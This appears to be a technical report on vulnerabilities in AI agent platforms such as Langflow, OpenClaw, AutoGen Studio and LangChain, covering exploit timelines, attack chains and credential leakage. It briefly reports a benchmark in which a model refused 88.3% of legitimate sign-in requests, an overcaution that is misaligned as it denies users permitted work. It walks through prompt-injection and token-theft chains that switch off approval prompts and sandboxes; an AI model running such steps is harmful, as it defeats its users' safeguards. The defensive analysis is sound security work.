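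This flaw, CVE-2025-3248, has a severity score of 9.8. The server could return the results of an attacker's code in its error messages, and Horizon3 used this to read its environment variables. On installations with logins turned on, these included the administrator's user name and password.

Parsing alone can find syntax errors, so a syntax check doesn't have to run any code. SonicWall makes the same distinction between static analysis and exec in its analysis of Langflow's validation code. The maintainers kept exec but required a login for the endpoint in version 1.3.0, released on 31 March 2025. Sunkavally noted that an ordinary user could still exploit the flaw to become an administrator, but could already do so through Langflow's normal features.

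The vulnerable code was about two years old when an outside researcher published an exploit for it on 9 April. Three days later, the security company VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited. On 5 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, its public list of flaws that attackers have used.

### Public flows

A Langflow user can mark a flow as public and share a link to it, for example to offer a chatbot on a website. Visitors don't have accounts, so the endpoint that runs public flows can't require a login.

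In early 2026 a researcher compared this endpoint with the one for logged-in users. The researcher reported on HackerNoon that both accepted an optional flow definition in requests. In the editor, this lets a user test changes without saving them. On the public endpoint, it let any visitor replace the owner's flow with their own, including the Python code in its boxes. Langflow ran some of that code while assembling the flow, so the attack worked even if the flow then failed.

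The attacker needed only the identifier of a public flow, which often appears in the shared link. The flaw, CVE-2026-33017, scored 9.3. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026) explains that the previous year's remedy, a login requirement, would have broken public flows. It recommends removing the optional definition so that visitors can run only the flow that the owner saved.

A separate OSV record lists 1.9.0 as the fixed version. In an advisory reproduced in Corgea's *Langflow*, Ori Lahav of the data-security company Rubrik also reported that the public endpoint ran code from visitors. OSV lists that report as CVE-2026-48519, fixed in 1.9.2, so an operator who stopped updating at 1.9.0 could not be sure the endpoint was safe.

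The maintainers merged a fix for CVE-2026-33017 on 10 March, then closed the advisory without publishing it. They were new to the process, and they reopened and published it after the researcher explained that users would get no automatic alert without a CVE number.

The advisory appeared in GitHub's database at 20:05 UTC on 17 March, and the security company Sysdig set up decoy Langflow servers within hours. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) records the first attack at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory appeared. By 20:55 an attacker was copying environment variables from a decoy. Sysdig saw attacks from six addresses over 48 hours, but four of them sent the same test and probably belonged to one operator.

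OSV's copy of the advisory, last modified 11 minutes after publication, contains a complete working demonstration of the attack. Sysdig nevertheless concluded that the attackers had built their exploits from the advisory's description alone, because no public exploit repository existed. The 20 hours may show how quickly attackers use published instructions rather than how quickly they can work out an attack themselves. Either way, operators had less than a day to react. According to a copy of the entry at GCVE, CISA added the flaw to its catalog on 25 March with a deadline of 8 April. The first attacker had reached the decoys a week before that entry appeared.

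### A file upload and an automatic login

The next flaw, CVE-2026-5027, was a path traversal, in which a file name includes a path leading out of the intended folder. Langflow saved uploaded files under the name given in the request without removing any such path, so a sender could write a file almost anywhere the server's account could. An attacker can use this to run code by writing a file to a location from which the system will later run it, as in the Semantic Kernel attack on the Windows Startup folder.

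The upload endpoint required a login, but Langflow logs users in automatically by default. VulnCheck told SecurityWeek that a stranger could obtain a valid session token with a single request and then use it to upload the file. The flaw scored 8.8, lower than the others, partly because the attack formally requires an account, but that requirement gave little protection under the default settings.

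The security company Tenable discovered the flaw, tried three times to reach the maintainers, starting in January, and published an alert in late March. The Hacker News (2026) still described the flaw as unpatched when VulnCheck reported attacks in June, but The Stack found that version 1.9.0 contained a fix. The first attacks that VulnCheck reported left only test files on its decoy servers.

In July 2026 the automatic login received its own CVE number, CVE-2026-9198. IBM, which now owns Langflow, explains in MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) that the automatic login gave an administrator's token to anyone on the network who requested one. With that token, a stranger could use the code checker from 2025, which still ran decorators and default values. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 are affected, so the login requirement added in 1.3.0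 had never protected an installation with default settings. IBM fixed the flaw in version 1.10.1, and on 4 August CISA listed it as exploited.

Langflow's design depends on a single condition. For every request r that can make the server run code supplied by the sender,

runs code(r) ⇒ logged in(r),

and strangers must not be able to log in. The 2025 patch restored this condition at one endpoint, but the public-flow endpoint still violated it. Automatic login satisfied the formula and made it useless, because every stranger counted as logged in. The maintainers could keep finding and closing such routes one at a time, but each new endpoint might add another. A sandbox around the code would have reduced the damage from every route that ended in exec, including the ones nobody had found.

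*Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity) lists 12 Langflow vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited by 11 August 2026. VulnCheck added eleven of them to its list in 2026, and six were also in CISA's catalog. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* (2026) reports 360 attempts to exploit another vulnerability, CVE-2026-0768, against decoys between 29 August and 1 September, from about 20 addresses. The vendor had not confirmed a fix by then.

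### What the attackers took

A Langflow server usually holds keys for model providers, databases and cloud services because its flows need them. In the March attacks, Sysdig saw one attacker print all environment variables, search for database files and .env files (text files in which developers often store keys), and copy the contents of the .env files. Another attacker listed the server's folders, then tried to download a second program from a machine prepared in advance.

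VulnCheck's decoys recorded what two attackers did over several weeks. The first used the file-upload flaw to open a shell on 20 May, almost three weeks before VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited. Over the following days the attacker installed remote-access software and an hourly scheduled task. On 30 May a Python program took about 20 seconds to search the server for credentials and send them to an outside address.

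The second attacker, who wanted computing power, got in on 22 April 2026 through CVE-2025-3248, a flaw that Langflow had fixed more than a year earlier. In late May the attacker started mining cryptocurrency. In June the attacker turned off the server's audit log, broke in again through another Langflow flaw, and began scanning for new targets.

These servers were decoys, so the records show what attackers look for but not how many organisations lost keys. VulnCheck also counted more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three of the flaws on its decoys. Most of these were automated repeats, since one attacker can make thousands of attempts.

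### How one link exposed an OpenClaw gateway

OpenClaw's gateway did require a token, but its own control page could give the token away. The page, called the Control UI, runs in the user's browser and stores the token so that the user doesn't have to enter it each time. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes how a security company turned this into a complete attack:

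1. The victim, who has already signed in to the Control UI, visits a hostile web page.
2. A script on that page opens the Control UI in another window, through a link that names the attacker's server as the gateway.
3. The Control UI accepts the address in the link, saves it, and connects immediately. Its first message includes the stored token, so the attacker's server now has it.
4. The hostile page, still open in the victim's browser, connects to the real gateway and presents the token.
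5. The script uses the gateway's own commands to turn off approval prompts and to move command execution from the sandbox to the host.
6. The script tells the gateway to run a command.

The attack took a fraction of a second, and the victim did not type or approve anything. The command in step 6 could read all four secrets on the example laptop.

The gateway let anyone with the token change the approval prompts and the sandbox, because the token carried administrator rights and the right to edit approval rules. Neither control was itself faulty, but turning on the sandbox did not protect users from this attack.

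GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.8 and lists 2026.1.29 as the fixed version. That version's Control UI asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before connecting. OpenClaw's developers, quoted by SecurityWeek, said the flaw affected any installation whose user had signed in to the Control UI. depthfirst advised users to replace any token that might have leaked.

### The false safety of local-only services

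Most people run OpenClaw's gateway on the loopback address (127.0.0.1, or "localhost"), which a computer uses to contact itself. Other computers can't connect to a service that listens only there, so developers often treat it as private and omit the checks they would put on a public website.

Listening only on the loopback address did not protect against CVE-2026-25253, because the attacker never had to connect to the laptop from outside. In step 3, the victim's browser made an outgoing connection to the attacker's server, which the gateway's listening address does not affect. In step 4, the browser connected to the gateway from the same computer. The loopback address blocks connections from other machines but allows them from a local browser, which runs scripts from every website its user visits.

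Browsers defend against this with the same-origin policy, which normally prevents a script from one origin from reading replies from another. An origin is a site's protocol, host name and port (the number that identifies a service on a machine). The policy does not cover WebSockets, which are long-lived, two-way connections that many control pages use. The browser only sends the server the origin of the page opening the connection. The server must decide whether to accept it, and OpenClaw's gateway accepted every origin.

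Langflow also did not properly validate the origin of requests. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this flaw, CVE-2025-34291, has a score of 9.4 and could give an attacker full control of the system. VulnCheck listed it as exploited in January 2026, and CISA did the same in May.

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, automatically started a web server whenever a user opened the program. The server required no login and ran shell commands for any program on the machine. It also sent browsers a permissive cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) setting, which exempted other websites from the same-origin policy. A website could therefore run commands on a visitor's computer without first stealing a token. GCVE's *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-22812, fixed in version 1.0.216. Someone had emailed the project about it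 on 17 November 2025 and received no response, according to the advisory text in Endor Labs' *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution*.

### When the agent opens the hostile page

An agent that browses the web can expose a local service even if its user never visits a hostile site. Microsoft (2026) demonstrated this with AutoGen Studio, a page for building prototypes with AutoGen, its open-source agent framework. The company called the attack AutoJack. A development version of AutoGen Studio had a WebSocket endpoint for starting the MCP servers that give an agent its tools. The endpoint lacked three protections:

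- It accepted connections with a local origin, on the assumption that only AutoGen Studio's own page would have one.
- It did not require a login. AutoGen Studio's general login check skipped this endpoint because the endpoint was supposed to do its own check, which nobody had written. Turning on logins in the settings did not change this.
- It took the name of the program to start from the web address of the request. It would start any program, whether or not the program was an MCP server.

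Microsoft's researchers built a small agent that summarises web pages and gave it the address of a page they controlled. When the agent's browser opened the page, a script on the page connected to AutoGen Studio, which then started the Windows calculator. An attacker could have started any other program with the developer's permissions. An attacker might use prompt injection to lead an agent to such a page, but once the agent opens it, the attack works even if the model follows no instructions on the page.

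Microsoft explains that the connection passed the origin check because the agent's browser runs on the same machine. This is puzzling, because a browser normally reports the site a page came from, wherever the browser runs. But other programs can report any origin, and agents often have tools that run such programs. The missing login is therefore the more serious fault, since requiring a token would have blocked any script without one, whatever origin it reported.

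AutoGen Studio's maintainers fixed the endpoint before it appeared in any official release. Only developers who had built AutoGen Studio from its main GitHub branch during a certain period were exposed. In the repaired version, the server requires a login and stores the name of the program it will launch. A WebSocket request can refer to that program only by a random identifier.

### A login that anyone can approve

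Paperclip is an open-source server that coordinates teams of agents, which its developers promote for running "zero-human companies". Its worst flaw affected its "authenticated" mode. Anyone could register without confirming an email address, according to SecurityBuzz's *Paperclip Vulnerabilities Show How AI Agent Configuration Becomes Code*. A new user could then request command-line access and approve their own request, which gave them high-level control of the server. The function for importing agents had weaker permission checks than other routes, so the attacker could import an agent whose configuration contained a command for the server to run.

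*Paperclip Vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Import Authorization Bypass* (MITRE, 2026) classifies this as improper authentication, missing authorization and an insecure default. Paperclip could identify the attacker's account, but it did not check whether that account should be able to approve itself. One of the Claw Chain flaws in OpenClaw was similar, because a program with a valid token could claim to be the owner.

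Tenable's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026) describes the Paperclip attack as a fully automated sequence of six requests that needed only the server's address. Version 2026.416.0 fixed the flaw in April 2026. Oasis Security published its research on 4 August, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* gives the flaw the maximum severity score, 10.0. Oasis also found two other flaws. Aviatrix reports that one of them, scored 9.6, let attackers run commands on a developer's own machine through Paperclip's default "local_trusted" mode.

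| Product | Missing check | Change in the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow, public flows | Whether the flow came from its owner or from a visitor | The advisory recommended running only saved flows |
| OpenClaw | Whether a link named the user's own gateway, and which website opened a connection | The user must confirm a new gateway |
| AutoGen Studio | Login, and which programs the endpoint could start | The endpoint requires a login, and the server stores the program's name |
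| OpenCode | Login, and which websites could send commands | Fixed in version 1.0.216 |
| Paperclip | Whether a user could approve their own access and import agents | Fixed in version 2026.416.0 |

### How many servers are exposed

Reports on these flaws often include a count of exposed servers. Companies such as Censys and Shodan get these counts by contacting internet addresses and looking for replies typical of a particular program. "Exposed" can mean reachable, unauthenticated, or vulnerable, and the reports don't always distinguish between them. A server is reachable if it responds to a stranger, unauthenticated if it gives that stranger access without a credential, and vulnerable if it runs a version with a particular flaw.

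A software vulnerability and a lack of authentication are separate problems, and a server can have either one alone. In early 2025, many Langflow servers were vulnerable even though their operators had turned on authentication, because the code checker did not require a login. A fully updated Langflow server with logins turned off has no flaw to patch, but any visitor can still run code on it.

| Program | Count | Date and method | Meaning |
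|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | More than 500 | April 2025, Censys | Reachable |
| Langflow | About 7,000 | June 2026, Censys | Reachable |
| Langflow | "Hundreds" | August 2026, VulnCheck's own scans | Reachable and vulnerable |
| OpenClaw | About 65,000 | 2026, Shodan | Reachable |
| OpenClaw | About 180,000 | 2026, ZoomEye | Reachable |

Sunkavally reported the first of these numbers, and VPN Central's *Langflow Vulnerability Exploited to Execute Malicious Code on Exposed AI Servers* reported the second. Cyera cited the OpenClaw counts in its report on Claw Chain. None of the five numbers is a count of unauthenticated servers. A researcher could count the unauthenticated Langflow servers by requesting an automatic login from each one, but this would give the researcher administrator access to strangers' machines, which may be illegal.

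VulnCheck's "hundreds" and the 7,000 from Censys do not establish that most reachable Langflow servers are safe, because the two companies scanned at different times with different methods, and VulnCheck may not be able to tell which version every server runs. ZoomEye found almost three times as many OpenClaw servers as Shodan, which shows how much the method matters. Any of these counts may also include decoys.

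GitHub stars are an even weaker guide to the number of exposed servers, because people can star a project without installing it. Sysdig nevertheless inferred from Langflow's 145,000 stars that many servers must be exposed.

Counts of servers reachable from the internet exclude most of the people at risk from CVE-2026-25253. A gateway that listens only on the loopback address doesn't appear in Censys, Shodan or ZoomEye, but a hostile web page could still reach it through its user's browser. The same is true of OpenCode. The number of people at risk depended on how many had a vulnerable version installed, which internet scans can't measure.

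### Repairing the interface

The most important change is to require authentication by default, on the loopback address as well as on the public internet. An installer can generate a random password or token so that users who change no settings still have some protection. Developers should also make the server refuse requests to any endpoint without a login rule, unless someone has deliberately made that endpoint public. AutoGen Studio's developers instead exempted a whole group of addresses from authentication and relied on someone to add the checks later. Operators who can't wait for such changes can put the server behind a proxy that requires a login for every address, as Microsoft recommends.

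Requiring a login does not protect the server if strangers can create accounts allowed to run code, so the server also needs to check authorization for each dangerous operation. Endpoints that must stay public should not accept code.

Origin checks protect against hostile websites. The server should compare the origin of each connection with the exact address of its own control page, including the port, and reject any that don't match. It has to do this for WebSockets too, and its CORS settings should not exempt other sites. Programs outside a browser can report a false origin, so the server should also require a login.

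The OpenClaw theft also depended on a token that the Control UI would send to any gateway. OpenClaw's confirmation prompt relies on the user to notice a wrong address, which is a weak defence if people read it no more carefully than the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. In a safer design, the Control UI would store the gateway's address with each token and send the token only to that address, much as browsers send a site's cookies only to that site. A link that named a new gateway would then open a connection without a token, and the user would have to sign in again.

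Developers can go further and never send the secret. In this design, which passkeys use for websites, the browser keeps a private key. The server sends a random number, and the browser signs it together with that server's address. An attacker's server would receive only a signature for its own address, which the real gateway would reject.

A hostile script running inside the Control UI could still use the key, because its connections would come from the right page and go to the right gateway. The gateway should therefore also require a fresh login before anyone turns off the sandbox or the approval prompts, so that an ordinary session can't disable them.

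## Where keys are stored and how they leak

An attacker who gets into an agent's server usually looks for keys next, as the intruders on the Langflow decoys did. A key is just text, so any copy works as well as the original. Agents make many copies during ordinary work, so an attacker may find one in a log or an old conversation without opening the file where the owner stored it.

Deleting a copy of a key stops anyone from reading that copy later, but it doesn't help if someone has already taken the key. The owner must then revoke the key with the service that issued it, which makes every copy useless, and create a new one.

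### One key in eight places

Suppose the programmer on the example laptop runs OpenClaw. The model API key starts in an environment variable, but over a few weeks of use it can spread to most of the places in the table below. The last row applies mainly to frameworks that save an agent's progress so it can resume later.

| Place | Who can read the key there | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The gateway, every program it starts, and usually other programs under the same account | Unsetting the variable and restarting everything that inherited it |
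| Configuration file | Any program under the user's account, including the agent's tools, and anyone with a backup | Putting a reference in place of the key, then deleting older copies |
| Secret store | The same people and programs, if the store is an unencrypted file | Deleting the entry and any backups |
| Process memory | Code in the same process, and administrators | Reloading the settings or restarting the process |
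| Log | Anyone who can open the log or receives a copy of it | Deleting the log and its copies |
| The model's context | The model provider, and anyone who can make the agent repeat it | Starting a new conversation, although the provider may keep the old requests |
| Saved conversation | Any program under the user's account, and anyone who shares the session | Deleting the transcript, its archives and cached copies |
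| Saved program state | Anyone who can read the state database, directly or through the application | Deleting the saved states |

If a key is in an environment variable, the programmer probably set it with a line in a shell startup file, which is a second, permanent copy. On Linux, a program can normally also read the starting environment of other programs under the same account. Even if a framework removes the key from a shell command's environment, the command can still read it from the gateway's.

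OpenClaw can store keys in its main settings file, a .env file or a database. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, users should assume that anything in the program's state folder may contain secrets. The recommended file permissions keep out other accounts on the computer, but not the agent's file tools and shell commands, which run under the owner's account.

The programmer may not know about every copy of a key. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* describes how OpenClaw's guided setup searches the computer for existing API keys and AI sign-ins, tests the chosen one and saves it.

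OpenClaw can optionally replace a key in its configuration with a SecretRef, a reference to a value kept elsewhere. In May 2026 OpenClaw warned that the agent could still read any key left in a file it could open, including model settings that the program had generated. OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model* therefore counts a migration as complete only when the user has removed these older copies and an audit command finds no more. Isolation or a credential proxy must also protect any key that can't use a SecretRef.

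A key can also be sent to the wrong server, even if the copy on disk is secure. A hostile project that the programmer downloads could include a .env file that tries to change where OpenClaw sends its requests. OpenClaw ignores such addresses in project files. It also ignores model keys there, because a hostile project could otherwise switch the agent to the attacker's account.

The gateway needs the real key in memory to call the model. For keys behind SecretRefs, OpenClaw passes a placeholder through most of its code and substitutes the real key just before sending the request, so logs and error messages normally contain only the placeholder. Some providers' libraries need the real key earlier, and in every case it stays in the same process's memory. A key in a plain environment variable, as in the example, has no placeholder.

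Keys get into logs through error messages and web addresses, since some services accept a key as part of the address. OpenClaw filters its logs and transcripts for secrets. Users can't turn the filter off, but they can add patterns for formats it doesn't recognise. According to OpenClaw's documentation, transcripts can still include secrets that a user pasted into the chat.

Pasting a key into the chat puts it in the model's context. Other parts of an agent application then copy it, because they are built to store and reuse what the model reads. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) lists the conversation history, execution traces and messages between agents among the places it can end up. Revoking a pasted key is easier than tracking down all the copies.

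A model that can use a credential may also send it to the wrong recipient. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested agents on legitimate sign-in tasks and on phishing, in which a message or site imitates a trusted one. Every model leaked sensitive information, both when the user asked the agent to sign in and when the agent worked without such a request. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones, leaked in 31.2% of cases when asked to sign in and 1.8% when not asked. But it also refused 88.3% of legitimate requests in the second setting, up from 6.6% in the first, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the agent doing less, not from better judgment about who should receive the credential.

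Any key that enters the context is also saved in the transcript. OpenClaw 2.0 moved transcripts from separate files into SQLite, a database stored in ordinary files on the computer, but the older transcript files can remain as archives. The Control UI also keeps a limited, unencrypted snapshot of the transcript in the browser's profile so that it can start faster. A programmer who wants to erase a leaked key has to check all three places. An incognito mode, off by default, keeps the conversation in memory and loses it when the gateway restarts, but the model provider still receives every message.

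### Skills that print their users' keys

Keys commonly pass from the environment into the model's context through skills. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied SkillsMP, a large marketplace for open-source skills. They copied its catalogue of 170,226 skills on 12 February 2026 and sampled 17,022 at random. They counted it as a leak when a credential reached a recipient or channel that the skill had not declared and did not need.

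1. They searched each skill's instructions and code for words and patterns associated with credentials, which left 8,679 skills.
2. They examined the matches more closely. In the code, they looked for credentials passed to functions that print, save or send data. In the instructions, they looked for sentences about storing or sending credentials, and for wording typical of prompt injection or social engineering. This left 3,156 skills.
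3. They ran each of these with Claude Code in a Docker container that held dummy keys, each with a unique marker. Every skill had three ordinary runs and three in which the material it processed contained hostile instructions. The researchers monitored network traffic, files and printed output, and 1,427 skills behaved suspiciously.
4. Three reviewers compared this behaviour with each skill's documentation. They judged 907 skills harmless, because a skill that reads email, for example, has to send a password to the mail server. They classed 437 as vulnerable through carelessness and 83 as malicious.

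The 520 affected skills made up 3.1% of the sample. They contained 1,708 separate issues, 1,371 in the carelessly written skills and 337 in the malicious ones.

Of the 1,371 issues in carelessly written skills, 1,007 (73.5%) exposed credentials through output. Most came from debug messages the developer had not removed, although the category also includes replies from online services. These issues make up 59% of the total for careless and malicious skills combined.

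Developers of ordinary programs often print a token to check that signing in worked, and the token appears only on their own screen. In an agent framework, printed output is the result of the tool call, so it goes into the model's context in step 5 of the loop. A Google Workspace skill printed two tokens, one of which could be used to get new tokens after the other expired. Chen and colleagues confirmed in their sandbox that a prompt injection could then extract both tokens, so an attacker does not need to break into the computer.

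Hardcoded credentials, which developers write directly into the published code, made up another 249 issues in 107 skills. These usually belong to the developer, while printed credentials belong to the person who installed the skill. One web-scraping skill contained its author's login cookies and attached them to every request, so all its users browsed in the author's session.

Another 110 issues involved passing credentials unsafely, such as in command-line arguments, which other programs on the computer can often see. The remaining five left credentials in files such as caches and shell histories. In one case, a skill for packaging macOS apps wrote a private key for signing software to a shared temporary folder.

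About 72% of the cases of hardcoded keys showed signs of AI-assisted programming, such as a mention of Copilot or Claude in the project's history. Chen and colleagues suggest that coding assistants spread insecure habits. This is plausible, but they don't report the share for skills without hardcoded keys, which could be similar if developers write most skills with AI help.

### The malicious skills

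Some of the 83 malicious skills were described as useful tools but were built to steal credentials. One offered weather forecasts, but its code also read the user's credential file and sent it to an address the attacker controlled. A skill for the Bybit cryptocurrency exchange contained a disguised command that downloaded and ran a script. The script displayed a fake macOS password window and monitored the clipboard for keys.

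Another skill, for Twitter, had malicious code hidden in its logo, an SVG file. SVG is an image format that can contain program code. When the agent's built-in browser displayed the logo, the code copied cookies and other browser data and sent them out. A person reviewing the skill's scripts could easily have overlooked the image.

More than a third of the malicious skills (37.3%) combined several kinds of attack. Most often, they disguised a command to get past automated scanners, then used it to give the attacker control of the machine. Of the 337 malicious issues, 176 involved code that lets an attacker run commands remotely, and 28 involved tricks or code aimed specifically at credentials. The count of 28 understates the risk to keys, because an attacker who controls the machine can take them too.

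A scanner that examines only code would have missed many of the affected skills. The leak depended on both the written instructions and the code in 397 of the 520 (76.3%). In one typical pattern, the instructions told the agent to pass the user's key to a function, which sent it somewhere the instructions did not mention. In another 16 skills, the leak depended on the instructions alone.

### How many of the leaks an attacker could use

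Chen and colleagues confirmed leaks in 466 of the 520 affected skills (89.6%) while the skills were running. They describe these leaks as exploitable during normal execution, without special privileges. "Normal" may overstate this, since only 283 of the 520 leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked at most once in those runs, but leaked when the researchers added hostile instructions.

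Printed output exposed the credential in 394 skills. An attacker would still need to get the key out of the model's context, such as through a prompt injection or access to a saved conversation. Another 68 skills sent the credential straight to an attacker's server. The remaining 54 skills, which are not counted in the 89.6%, had hardcoded keys that did not appear at runtime. These may be the easiest to steal, since anyone can read them in the public source code.

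Deleting a hardcoded key often failed to remove it from public view. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills and developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases. The same keys remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies of a project that other people keep under their own accounts and that don't automatically receive the original developer's deletions. Malicious code persisted in the same way. One payload appeared in 330 files across 70 repositories under 15 skill names. Developers can revoke a copied key to make it harmless, but they have no comparable way to disable copied malware.

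These numbers come from one marketplace on one date, and the rate may differ on ClawHub, OpenClaw's own marketplace. The large sample gives a precise estimate of what the method detects, but the method misses some leaks. The detailed code search covered only Python and JavaScript and did not follow a key after the program copied it to another variable. Each run also had a two-minute limit, so a skill that waited longer before stealing anything would have looked harmless. The true share on SkillsMP was therefore probably above 3.1%.

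Chen and colleagues recommend that frameworks filter recognisable credentials out of printed output before it reaches the model. This would address the largest category without waiting for thousands of developers to clean up their skills, but like OpenClaw's log filter, it would miss credentials in formats it doesn't recognise.

### How loading saved data exposed LangChain users' keys

Serialization turns an object, such as a message with its sender and settings, into text or bytes that a program can store or send. Deserialization rebuilds the object from that data.

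LangChain marks its own objects in serialized data with a reserved label, "lc". The loading function rebuilds the object described by any record with this label and treats everything else as ordinary data. In place of an API key, LangChain writes a special secret record with the name of the environment variable that holds the key, so the loader can look up the value again. This is a sensible way to keep keys out of saved files, as long as only LangChain can create such records.

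In December 2025, Yarden Porat reported that outsiders could create them too. The flaw, CVE-2025-68664, has a severity score of 9.3. Cyata (2025) explains that the mistake was in the function that saves data, which did not check whether ordinary data happened to contain the reserved label. An attack could work as follows:

1. A prompt injection leads the model to include extra data in its reply, in the form of a LangChain secret record that names an environment variable.
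2. The application saves the reply or passes it to another component. LangChain serializes the extra data without marking it as ordinary.
3. A later step loads the data. The loader finds the reserved label and treats the record as one of LangChain's own.
4. The loader replaces the record with the value of the environment variable, which may be the model API key.
5. The key is now part of the loaded data. If the application shows that data to the attacker, or puts it into the model's context, the key has leaked.

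An attacker could sometimes steal a secret without seeing the result. LangChain's loader could build only objects of approved types, but creating some of them had side effects. Porat found that one such object, for Amazon's AI models, sent a web request as soon as the loader created it. The attacker could choose the address and have the loader put a secret in the request.

A safe pair of functions returns ordinary data unchanged. For every piece of ordinary data d,

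load(save(d)) = d.

LangChain violated this rule when d contained the reserved label. The usual remedy is escaping, which means marking the label so that the loader treats it as plain data. LangChain's saving functions had lacked this step for about two and a half years. Researchers looking for dangerous loading code could easily miss the flaw because it was an omission in the saving code.

GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), a copy of the GitHub advisory, lists twelve affected uses, including message history, some caches and an older version of event streaming. Part of the data involved came from the model, and a stranger's text can influence what the model writes. Many developers would still have considered the data safe because their own application had saved it.

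Versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81 of langchain-core escape the label. They also change three defaults in the loader:

- It no longer looks up secrets in the environment unless the developer turns this on.
- It accepts a narrower list of object types.
- It blocks templates in the Jinja2 format, which can run Python code.

The first of these changes protects keys best, because it would still stop the lookup if someone found another way to forge a secret record. Porat had not found a way to run code through the loader alone, but an application that later used a forged template could have run it.

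LangChain's JavaScript version had the same fault, according to GCVE's *GHSA-R399-636X-V7F6* (2025). GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) describes older Python functions that still set the loader to accept every approved type, overriding the new, narrower default. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (2026) gives this later flaw a score of 8.2.

### LangGraph's saved states

LangGraph is an extension of LangChain for agents that work through many steps. It saves a checkpoint of the agent's state at each step so the agent can resume after an interruption. The state usually includes the conversation, so a key that a skill prints may remain in the checkpoints as well as in the transcript.

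Porat also found that an attacker could use the checkpoint system to take over the server. Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, a report for the security company Check Point, describes three flaws. Two of them formed a chain in applications that let users search an agent's history with a filter:

1. LangGraph built a database query from the filter. In its SQLite component, it passed the filter's values to the database separately from the query, which is safe, but pasted the field names into the query's text. A crafted field name could therefore change the query (CVE-2025-67644).
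2. The changed query returned an extra row that looked like a checkpoint and contained the attacker's data.
3. LangGraph deserialized that row. Its format allowed a record to name any Python function and a value to give it, and the loader called the function (CVE-2026-28277).

The attacker didn't need to write to the database, because the false checkpoint existed only in the query's results. The code then ran in the server's process and could read any keys there. The Hacker News (2026) lists CVSS severity scores of 7.3 for the first flaw and 6.8 for the second. Neither score is critical, but together the flaws gave the attacker full control of the server. CVSS scores each flaw separately, so an operator who sorted updates by score might have postponed both.

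The third flaw, CVE-2026-27022, was the same kind of query injection in the component for Redis, another database.

Porat reported all three on 19 November 2025. LangChain broke the attack chain on 10 December by fixing the SQLite query in version 3.0.1 of that component. Fixes for Redis and the unsafe loader followed in February and March 2026. Until the loader was fixed, someone who could write to the checkpoint database by other means might still have used the loader to run code.

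LangGraph has more than 50 million downloads a month, but far fewer installations were at risk. The flaw was exploitable only if the operator hosted LangGraph with SQLite or Redis and the application let outsiders control the filter. LangChain's own hosting service uses PostgreSQL and was not vulnerable.

### OpenClaw's secret store

OpenClaw 2.0 has a shared secret store, which users manage through the Control UI or the command line. It holds two kinds of entry, according to OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*. "Agent-readable" values go to shell commands on the host as plain text, and the agent can print or send them. "Protected" values are write-only, so neither the Control UI nor the command-line listing shows them after the user saves them.

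The store also lets users avoid pasting keys into the chat. The agent can ask for a key by name, and the user types the value into a masked field that sends it straight to the store, so it does not enter the conversation or the model's context.

OpenClaw keeps credentials in an unencrypted SQLite file that only the owner's account has permission to read. Its documentation warned that values in the store "are not encrypted at rest". ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of The Register's review, lists the lack of encryption among the weaknesses of the 2.0 release. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, had already rated plain-text credential files in earlier versions as a critical threat.

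The word "protected" can mislead because it applies only to OpenClaw's own interfaces. A shell command on the host can still open the database file directly. OpenClaw's *Secrets* says that the store doesn't stop an agent with host access from reading files, and it relies on the sandbox to prevent this. The sandbox is off by default.

### What encryption at rest would change

Encryption at rest means storing data so that it cannot be read without a decryption key. It would help against someone who had only the store's file, perhaps from a backup, a cloud-synchronised folder or an accidental upload. It would also protect the file if a permissions mistake let other accounts on the computer read it.

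OpenClaw recommends encrypting the whole disk, which protects the data on a stolen laptop that is switched off. But once the user has signed in, the operating system decrypts files for any program allowed to open them. A backup program would therefore copy the store in readable form unless OpenClaw had encrypted it separately.

Neither kind of encryption would do much against a hostile command that the agent runs. OpenClaw must use the stored keys, often after a restart with nobody at the computer, so it needs the decryption key too. There are several places to keep it:

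- In another file under the same account, where a hostile command could read both files.
- In the operating system's keychain, a protected store for passwords. The command might be unable to copy the decryption key but could perhaps get a program with access to use it.
- In the user's head, as a password to type at every start. The files on disk would then be useless by themselves, but scheduled tasks would wait after each restart until someone typed the password. The decrypted keys would also still be in the gateway's memory.

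Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* likewise argues that encryption isn't the fix, since every skill reads the same file. Auth0 has an interest in this conclusion because it sells identity services and proposes a different system for granting access, but the argument is sound for any skill that runs with the gateway's permissions. A separate user account or a sandbox that hides the credential store would stop the agent's commands from reading it, even without encryption.

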